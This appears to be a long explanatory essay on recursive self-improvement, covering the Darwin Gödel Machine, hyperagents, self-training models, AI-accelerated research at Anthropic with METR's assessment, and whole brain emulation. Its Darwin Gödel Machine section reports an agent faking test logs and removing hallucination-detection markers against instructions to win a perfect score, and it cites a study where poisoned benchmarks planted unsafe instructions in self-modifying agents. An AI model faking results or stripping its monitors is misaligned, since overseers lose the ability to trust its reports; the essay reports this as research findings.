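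The comparison has weaknesses. The full SWE-bench run cost about twice as much as the version without recursion, so the extra spending may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Each round on SWE-bench took about eight hours, with two rounds running at a time. Ord's estimate that improving a scaffold takes seconds covers writing and running some code, but testing whether the new code helps takes much longer. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350, and tests probably used most of the budget.

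### When the agent gamed its score

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests the agent had never run. The log then became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated the tests as passed.

The researchers tried using the system to solve this problem. They inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool's output. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements, such as deleting fake tool output. Another got a perfect score after only two edits because it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and the detector found nothing.

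EURISKO cheated in a similar way until Lenat moved some code out of its reach. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. They discovered that the markers had been removed because the archive records every change, but someone still had to read the changes.

### Why it worked on coding

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit only its scaffold. It could not change the weights of its language models, the rule for choosing parents, the test problems or the instructions o1 followed when proposing improvements. The agent was therefore only part of the system that produced the improvements.

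The researchers tested the agent on coding because it needs the same skill to change itself. An agent that gets better at fixing other people's programs should also get better at fixing its own, an advantage that a skill like writing poems would not give it.

Even in coding, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, found that an agent's score on coding problems often doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. Its system therefore judges an agent by the scores of its descendants, much as a breeder might prefer an unimpressive bull whose daughters give a lot of milk. This takes longer, since the system has to produce some descendants before it can judge the parent.

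*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another design, Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. It doesn't have to wait for a separate round of testing, but there is less evidence that a new tool will help with other problems.

### Hyperagents

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also made the procedure for proposing changes editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that improves the program. The improving part can rewrite both the task part and itself. Its initial instructions were little more than to modify any part of the code.

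Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, about as much as the original system. The researchers then tried three tasks other than fixing code. The table shows the median of five runs on problems the agents had not seen during the search.

| Task | Start | End | Hand-built comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71% | 63% |
| Designing rewards for a simulated robot (score) | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |
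| Grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems | 0% | 61% | 67% |

The starting agent's scores of zero are misleading because it failed to give its answers in the required format. Guessing whether a paper was accepted would give the right answer about half the time, so the real gain on that task was closer to 20 points than to 71.

The robot task is a better example of a new ability. The agent had to write a reward function, the code that scores a robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, it had to raise its body as high as possible. The obvious reward function gives points for height, and a robot trained with it learns to stand tall and stay there. Robots trained with the hyperagents' functions almost always learned to jump.

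The original Darwin Gödel Machine had median scores of zero on the paper and robot tasks. When the researchers rewrote its instructions for these tasks by hand, it reached 59% and 0.348 respectively. The hyperagents did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their main advantage was that they did not need anyone to rewrite their instructions.

The hyperagents made some later improvements easier by adding a record of each version's scores and a memory for notes on what had worked. In one run, a hyperagent noted that a version had become too lenient, accepting 94% of papers, and proposed stricter rules for the next one. Engelbart would have called adding these tools a C activity, since it improves how the system improves itself.

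### Whether better improving carried over

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether hyperagents had learned something general about improvement. They took improving parts that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, froze them so that any gain had to come from what they had already learned, and gave them 50 rounds to build a mathematics grader. The resulting graders reached 63%, while the original improving part usually produced none that worked.

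When the researchers moved only the improving part of the hyperagents, the gain was 62 points, compared with 10 when they moved only the part that did the paper and robot tasks. This is good evidence that skill at improving can carry over to a new task, which the studies of memory training mostly failed to find in people.

But experience from the other tasks may give hyperagents only an early advantage. When the original hyperagents could edit the part of their own code that makes improvements for 200 rounds, they reached 61% on mathematics grading. Hyperagents that began with the experience from the other tasks reached 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the early gain was also just from getting the answer format right.

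In the main experiments, people still wrote the rule for choosing parents. A further experiment let hyperagents change the rule, starting from random choice. Their average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice throughout and 0.53 for the researchers' own rule. These differences were not significant either, so the experiment gave no evidence that hyperagents could design a better rule than people had.

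### A model that writes its own training data

All these agents leave their model's weights unchanged. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that does change them. The model writes its own study notes, and an ordinary training program adjusts the weights to fit them. The model doesn't pick the new values itself, since it can't tell what most of its weights do.

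In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights read a short passage, wrote notes on some of its implications and trained on them. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. The researchers had the model write several sets of notes for each passage, and trained it to write more like the sets that led to the best answers. After two rounds, it answered 47.0% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5%, and training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%.

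SEAL therefore made a model better at producing its own updates, but the method needed questions with known answers to tell good notes from bad ones. The model also did worse on questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

In other methods, the model also writes the questions. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes Absolute Zero, which generates its own reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code. The system needs no human answers, but it works only for tasks that a computer can check.

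### Whether the gains compound

An improver that never changes can still produce a long series of gains, so a steadily rising score does not show that gains compound. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then comparing how much each improves that system. They report two such tests, which gave different results.

MetaRSI-v1 can update its training data, scaffold and model, as well as the policies it uses to improve them. In the second stage of one test, it gained 7.2 points with updated policies and 4.9 without the update. Over five stages, it gained 26.2 points with policy updates and 20.7 without. The updates therefore increased the total gain by about a quarter, not counting the resources they used. But the gain per stage shrank in both cases, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

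AIDE², which rewrites an AI research agent, showed no such benefit. The researchers replaced the original improver with one of the improved research agents and compared the two in three runs of 50 steps each. The two ended with scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart. An agent can evidently become better at research without becoming better at improving research agents.

Neither test shows improvement speeding up from round to round. *Hyperagents* reports that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and suggests that the fixed set of tasks and tests may be why.

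### What stops them

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and identifies a recurring bottleneck in how systems judge their own changes. Self-improvement was strongest where a program could check the result, as in mathematics and coding, and weakest where a model evaluated its own work. The survey cites a study of literary translation in which asking models to revise their drafts mainly improved style and fluency, while accuracy improved only slightly and inconsistently.

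Even a sound test can give misleading results when a system uses it many times. Suppose 20 agents would each solve 40% of problems in the long run, and each tries 60 problems. The best score will average about 52% through luck alone. A system that selects the top scorer will therefore record a gain of about 12 points even though no agent has improved.

Something like this probably happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 problems that guided the search, but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. Testing on more problems would reduce the error but make each round slower and more expensive.

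The gains also don't always transfer to other models. Zhang and colleagues found that the scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold from the Polyglot run had more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model used in that search, but it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Most of the changes in that scaffold had probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have.

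Changes can also damage abilities the system already had. Nearly half of the new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run could no longer edit code properly. The system could discard them and go back to an earlier agent, which is an advantage over a mill or a person. But it detected the damage only because it tested for that ability. Liu and colleagues describe research in which agents became less safe as they built up memories and tools, even though each addition had helped with the immediate task.

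Models that train on their own output also face model collapse, in which rare knowledge disappears over many generations and the output becomes more uniform. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences a model writes contains a certain rare construction. If the model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it, and the successor may never learn it. Keeping some of the original human data in the training mix helps. Filtering out wrong answers also helps, but a filter can't restore a correct idea that the model has stopped producing.

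Errors can also outlast the test that caused them. Liu and colleagues cite *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, in which researchers tampered with a benchmark so that self-modifying coding agents adopted unsafe instructions. Later versions kept the instructions even after the researchers switched to a clean benchmark. Removing the instructions from the version that first adopted them would not have been enough, because later versions had already inherited them.

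## Anthropic in 2026: an organisation that uses its own models to build the next ones

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the tools around a language model and left the model unchanged. A company that develops models can also train a better model and use it to work on the next one. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it has published figures on this work and in 2026 let outside researchers study its internal data.

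Anthropic's staff decide what to work on. Claude writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, and people judge which results to trust. The company then trains a new model, which takes a lot of computing power and usually months. Staff start using the new model before the public can, so the next round begins with a better assistant.

Claude can't edit its own weights at will anywhere in this loop. It may write part of a training program, but that program sets the weights of a new model. Anthropic is enhancing itself, in a way that a textile mill could not, because part of its research labour is software. The company can run as many copies of Claude as its computers allow and upgrade them all at once, whereas a mill often lost good practices when its manager left.

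### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude's role in the work grew. Staff wrote all the code themselves until 2023, then began copying snippets from chatbots. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, could edit files and run programs. By mid-2026, agents worked for hours at a time and gave tasks to other agents.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

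The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is doubtful too. It was the median answer in a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much.

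Anthropic's other tests have clearer scores. It gives every new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results don't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement and the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which suits today's agents best.

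In a more ambitious project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The stronger model scored 0% if it did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, perhaps because the agents had partly fitted it to the test.

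Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good next step in an investigation. It picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. Various Claude models were given only the session up to that point and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

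The researchers had chosen poorly at all these moments, so they were unusually easy to beat. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge was not simply favouring Claude. If the 64% and 20% rates held generally, Claude's choice would be better more than half the time only if researchers chose poorly at over two-thirds of their decisions.

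### From more code to faster research

Eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, because researchers do other things besides coding. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

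Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent on coding and five on choosing the question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, it takes 0.6 days and the project takes 5.6, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take five days, so faster coding alone can at most double the researcher's pace.

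But if every project needed the same mix of work, the researcher would finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much. Either much of the extra code wasn't very useful, or the engineers had changed how they worked, for example by trying ten ideas quickly instead of spending a day deciding which one to try.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a model that allows for such changes to convert the increase in code into an increase in research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much output. That figure stays between 2.7 and 3 if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a worse substitute, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so eight times as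 much code implies that coding became more than 20 times as fast. If it is a better one, they will have moved time towards coding, and a speedup of about five is enough.

The amount of code may overstate the work done, because programmers in METR's early trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar work when they used AI. Correcting for that brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he calls this his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

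That figure covers only researchers' output. Progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments, which coding agents do not increase. Under one common assumption about how much researchers' output and computing power each matter, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

### METR's assessment

Outsiders had little way to check any of this until November 5, 2026, when the nonprofit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use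 of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal). METR based it partly on how quickly scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025.

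| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Part of the difficulty is deciding when the faster trend began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows this with Anthropic's spring data, in which progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came with the next version, Opus 4.6. The second figure is higher because a trend starting at Opus 4.6 consists mostly of one large jump to Mythos Preview two months later.

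METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach full marks on them. METR is uncertain how well any of these scores reflect ability at messier work.

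METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It did not find that Claude was improving itself without people. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

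According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Readers can't examine the reasons because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching its conclusions, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

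Outsiders can roughly compare the measured acceleration with the scores of released models. They have to rely on METR's judgment of how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

### How much of the credit belongs to AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is lower than METR's figure of 80%. If AI helps researchers produce twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to provide twice as much computing power for testing them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments need computing power too. Tadepalli's model gives research labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power for research a weight of 0.45. If both grow in proportion, labour gets 55% of the credit for the progress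 they produce together. AI's share of the whole acceleration then falls to about 44%.

This assumes that Anthropic could get the extra computing power easily. Chips are expensive, and the company also needs them for customers and training runs. If it added less than the model predicts, AI's share would be higher. AI was arguably also indirectly responsible for the extra computing power, since the company needed it only because AI had given researchers more to test. But having more to test would not have helped the researchers if there had been no chips to buy.

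Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, asks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much more productive researchers must have become for the overall pace of progress to double. Suppose that better software and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If researchers and experiments matter equally to software progress, and only the researchers speed up, they have to work nine times as fast to triple it.

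Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 now that researchers are using up the easier ideas more quickly. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speedup needed to double progress at around 5, and Anthropic itself had suggested roughly ten times the gain it was then observing. Because these conversions differ so much, staff reports of their own productivity are a poor guide to how fast the models are improving.

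### Anthropic's reports on its own risks

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic therefore has to judge its own rate of progress in risk reports, which METR reviews.

METR (2026) agreed with the report for February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. The staff survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it.

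In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as large but less than double. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have been more informative, especially since the company's own threshold was two. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

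According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks, based on METR's assessment, that the company had already crossed it.

### What still slows the loop

As Claude wrote more code, human code review became a bottleneck, which Anthropic cites as an example of Amdahl's law. If the ten-day project had included one day of review, and Claude's extra code had doubled that to two, the added day would have offset part of the time saved on coding. Claude now reads every proposed change before engineers merge it. Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company could remove the delay by letting Claude approve its own code, but many bugs like the other two-thirds might then reach customers. The organisation has to decide how much to check, and as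 models write code faster, careful checking takes up a larger share of development time.

Choosing a direction is partly an organisational problem too. Staff have more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to turn most of them down. Models are still weak at this kind of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests to include work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. It is hard to train a model to choose research directions because people may need months to find out whether a direction was good, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer in seconds.

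Anthropic argues that Claude may not need to produce big new ideas to speed up AI research, because such ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good reason to expect faster progress with existing methods, but Claude's skill at this work would help less if those methods stopped working and the company needed a new idea.

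Anthropic estimated that by September Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this figure along with two other kinds of measurement, which cover how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

Computing power and training time are physical limits, though money can loosen them. Anthropic can start another copy of Claude almost at once, but the copy needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. Economists disagree about how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. A new model can't help with research until its training has finished. Anthropic expects that even if AI did all the research, the pace of progress would depend on computing power and on how quickly AI found more efficient ways to use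 it.

The company can also choose to slow down. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

If a company waited 14 days before using each new model for its own research, the wait would lengthen the generation time. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, and at that pace two weeks would be almost a quarter of the generation time. But the company would still be using the previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the extra help that the new one could have given.

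Postponing a training run might not change much either. If smaller-scale research continued during the delay, the postponed run could start with better methods. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead, and so would achieve much less than a pause that several companies could verify. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

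### Other companies

Much less is known about how quickly AI is speeding up research elsewhere. In 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he expected his company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one was a few years away. OpenAI also uses AI agents internally. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors those agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this.

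METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is the closest thing to an industry estimate, but it measures how fast models are improving, not how much AI contributed. A company whose models improved at a steady pace might still be getting a lot of help from AI. Bloom and colleagues found that chip companies needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying some of the same kind of extra labour at AI developers.

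## A human mind run as software

An AI is a different kind of mind from a person, and it also runs on a medium that people can copy, save and edit. Comparing Claude with a student on dual n-back can't show which difference matters more. Whole brain emulation would separate the two. It means scanning a particular brain and building a program that copies how it works closely enough to behave the same way. An emulated person would keep their memories, talents and bad habits but would exist as a computer file.

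If a person run as software could improve quickly, the slow progress of human self-enhancement would be due to the biological brain rather than the kind of mind. If they couldn't, access to one's own mind must help less than it seems. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, so for now this is a thought experiment.

### What an emulation requires

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap drawn up after a workshop in Oxford, divides the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation.

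Technicians would first preserve the brain chemically, cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, a process that destroys the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so each point in the images would have to measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

Software would then trace every neuron through the slices, identify its type and estimate the strength of its connections. Researchers would need a mathematical model of how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. Finally, a computer would run all the models together, along with a simulated body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation think and perceive less well within days.

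The computing power needed depends on how much detail the emulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10¹⁸ calculations per second if it is enough to model when each neuron fires, and 10²⁵ if the model must also include the chemistry inside cells. Emulation can work only if there is a level below which finer details don't matter, and their plan assumes that brains have one. Computers do, since someone can copy a computer's logic without modelling the electrons in its chips.

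The roadmap for brain emulation requires researchers to know the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but not how the brain produces intelligence. Similarly, Intel's engineers could copy a factory without knowing which details mattered. This makes emulation easier, but the emulated person would know no more about how their mind worked than before.

### Where the work stands in 2026

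Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The latest, published in September 2026, covers the 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. For larger animals, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes only small samples. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, or 0.2% of the brain. A human sample of the same size is less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

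The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that having people check the tracing of one mouse brain would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. AI tools now make far fewer tracing errors, so that estimate is probably too high.

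A map is also not enough to run a brain, as biologists found with the worm. It gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 fly simulation that filled these gaps by giving every neuron the same settings and setting the strength of each connection to the number on the map times a single constant. The simulation still reproduced some simple behaviour.

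In March 2026 Eon Systems linked a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons to a virtual body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this fly cannot form memories, because the simulation has no rules for changing its connections. An emulated person with the same defect couldn't learn or improve. After hobbyists used the new male fly map to make virtual flies play video games, Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from the senses to movement.

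Recordings from living brains could supply some of the missing settings, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. In mice, the highest share so far is about 1%. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that powerful AI could speed up the research but would also remove some of the reasons for doing it.

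### Faster, copied and restored

An emulated person could think faster on a faster computer. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that even a 10% increase in speed would add more than a month of thinking time each year. At 100 times normal speed, a person could do a century of thinking in a year, but an experiment on mice would take as long as it does now because the mice would not grow or respond any faster.

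The first emulations might well run slower than a living brain. Speeding them up would require keeping the hardware closer together. A signal takes at least a thousandth of a second to cross a brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the computers running an emulation at normal speed could be that far apart. At 1,000 times normal speed, they would have to be within 300 metres of each other.

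Copying would shorten the generation time more, because a copy of an emulated researcher would need no childhood or training and could start work as soon as a computer was available.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests saving an emulation when it is rested and alert, then starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task and deleting that copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. The gain would be a one-time improvement, because repeating the method adds nothing once every copy starts at its best.

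### A thousand copies, each with one change

Shulman and Sotala both see more potential in experiments on copies. Suppose researchers have 1,000 ideas for small changes to an emulated brain, such as strengthening one type of connection by 2%. Suppose also that one of these changes would raise the person's IQ score by 1.5 points and the rest would do nothing.

A clinical trial of all 1,000 changes, with about 1,600 people per group and one shared control group, would need about 1.6 million volunteers, mainly because people differ so much from one another.

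Copies of one person all start the same, so the only remaining noise is chance variation from one test to the next, say with a standard deviation of 5 points. One test per copy would still be too few, because even if none of the changes did anything, the luckiest of 1,000 copies would score about 16 points too high. The researchers therefore test each changed copy 100 times, restoring it to the same saved state each time, which cuts the error in its average to half a point. The useful change then has a better than 80% chance of being among the top 20. They test those 20 another 1,000 times each, with new questions. If all 20 changes were useless, the best would now come out only about 0.3 points ahead by luck, so a real gain of 1.5 points stands out.

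That makes 120,000 tests. If each takes three hours and 1,000 copies run at a time at normal speed, the experiment takes 15 days.

| | Clinical trial | Copies of one emulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 1.6 million volunteers | 1,000 copies at a time |
| Time | Months or years | 15 days |
| Repeating a test | People remember the questions | The copy starts again from a saved state |
| A harmful change | May last | Researchers can go back to the original |
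| Who benefits | People in general | Perhaps only this person |

If every round found an equally good change and the effects added together, a year of such rounds would raise the score by about 36 points. No programme of training, drugs or schooling has come close to that in adults. This is the strongest argument that the medium holds people back.

It is also an optimistic case. Shulman expects most changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, and says some of the successes would depend on one person's quirks. Two weeks of tests would miss harm that takes years to appear, although an emulation running at 100 times normal speed could live through ten years in about five weeks. A search that keeps whatever raises an IQ score may soon find changes that help only with IQ tests, just as memory training mostly helped with memory tasks.

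### Tangled parts

The thousand-copy experiment requires only things to try, not an understanding of the brain. That understanding would be hard to get. A human brain has about 10¹⁵ connections, and reading them at one a second would take 32 million years. The microprocessor study suggests that even perfect recordings would not be enough to show how the brain works. Researchers could, however, do any experiment they liked on an emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it would be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. Researchers might then come to understand the brain much faster, but the emulated person would not have that understanding from the start.

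Researchers may also be unable to alter one part of a mind without disturbing others. If changes affect one another, as practices did in the textile mills, testing them separately is not enough. A thousand changes make 499,500 pairs, and running them all through the first stage of the experiment would take the same computers about 17 years.

Backpropagation avoids this kind of search by adjusting every connection at once, and some brain-simulation software now supports it. But Mineault says that when virtual flies are trained this way, the wiring map becomes "beside the point". A person whose connections had all changed to raise a test score might no longer be recognisably the same person, and the experiment would then be training an AI that began as a human brain.

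Sotala expects self-modification to be harder for emulated people than for an AI designed to be easy to understand. If minds can be separated into modules, an emulated person might add a new one, such as the sense for computer code that Yudkowsky imagined. Adding a better module for designing modules would be full recursive self-improvement. If minds can't be separated this way, Sotala thinks improvement would still be possible by trying out many related designs, but it would be slower.

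People who change their own motives also risk being unable to see that the change was a mistake. Sotala imagines an emulated person who removes the stress of friends dying by giving themselves the delusion that the friends are still alive. That person would then see no reason to reverse the change. An outside team with a saved copy could reverse it, if the team had the authority to overrule the person.

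Chalmers thought that emulation alone would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because even a perfect method of copying brains would produce only more human-level minds. But he thought that fast or numerous emulated researchers could build a more intelligent AI by some other method much sooner than living people could, or might learn to modify emulated brains. The emulated people could then start Good's chain of successors without improving themselves.

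### Copied workers and copied teams

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what might happen if people could copy an emulated mind, change its speed and make a few crude adjustments, but couldn't redesign it because the brain is too complicated. The effects would still be enormous. Employers would copy the best workers who accepted the lowest pay, until wages fell to the cost of running the hardware. Shulman, drawing on Hanson's earlier work, says the economy might double every few weeks or less.

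Hanson's world would have something like Ord's labour explosion, but with copied people instead of AI systems. Copying minds and running them faster would be enough to transform the economy, and the ability to redesign them might add little at first.

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will accept deletion for their shared aims. Such a group would avoid some of the problems that hold organisations back. Unlike the Indian mill owners, who relied on relatives, a superorganism could fill every post with a copy whose loyalty it had already tested. It could also replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time, before new experiences changed the old one's values.

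The same resets would erase what each copy had learned. A superorganism could save a new version after a useful lesson, but that version would also keep any change in the copy's values. A team of one person's copies would also share that person's blind spots, and would start with the kind of uniform beliefs that held back learning in March's simulation. A team made up of several people's copies would have less of this problem, but would again have to settle disagreements.

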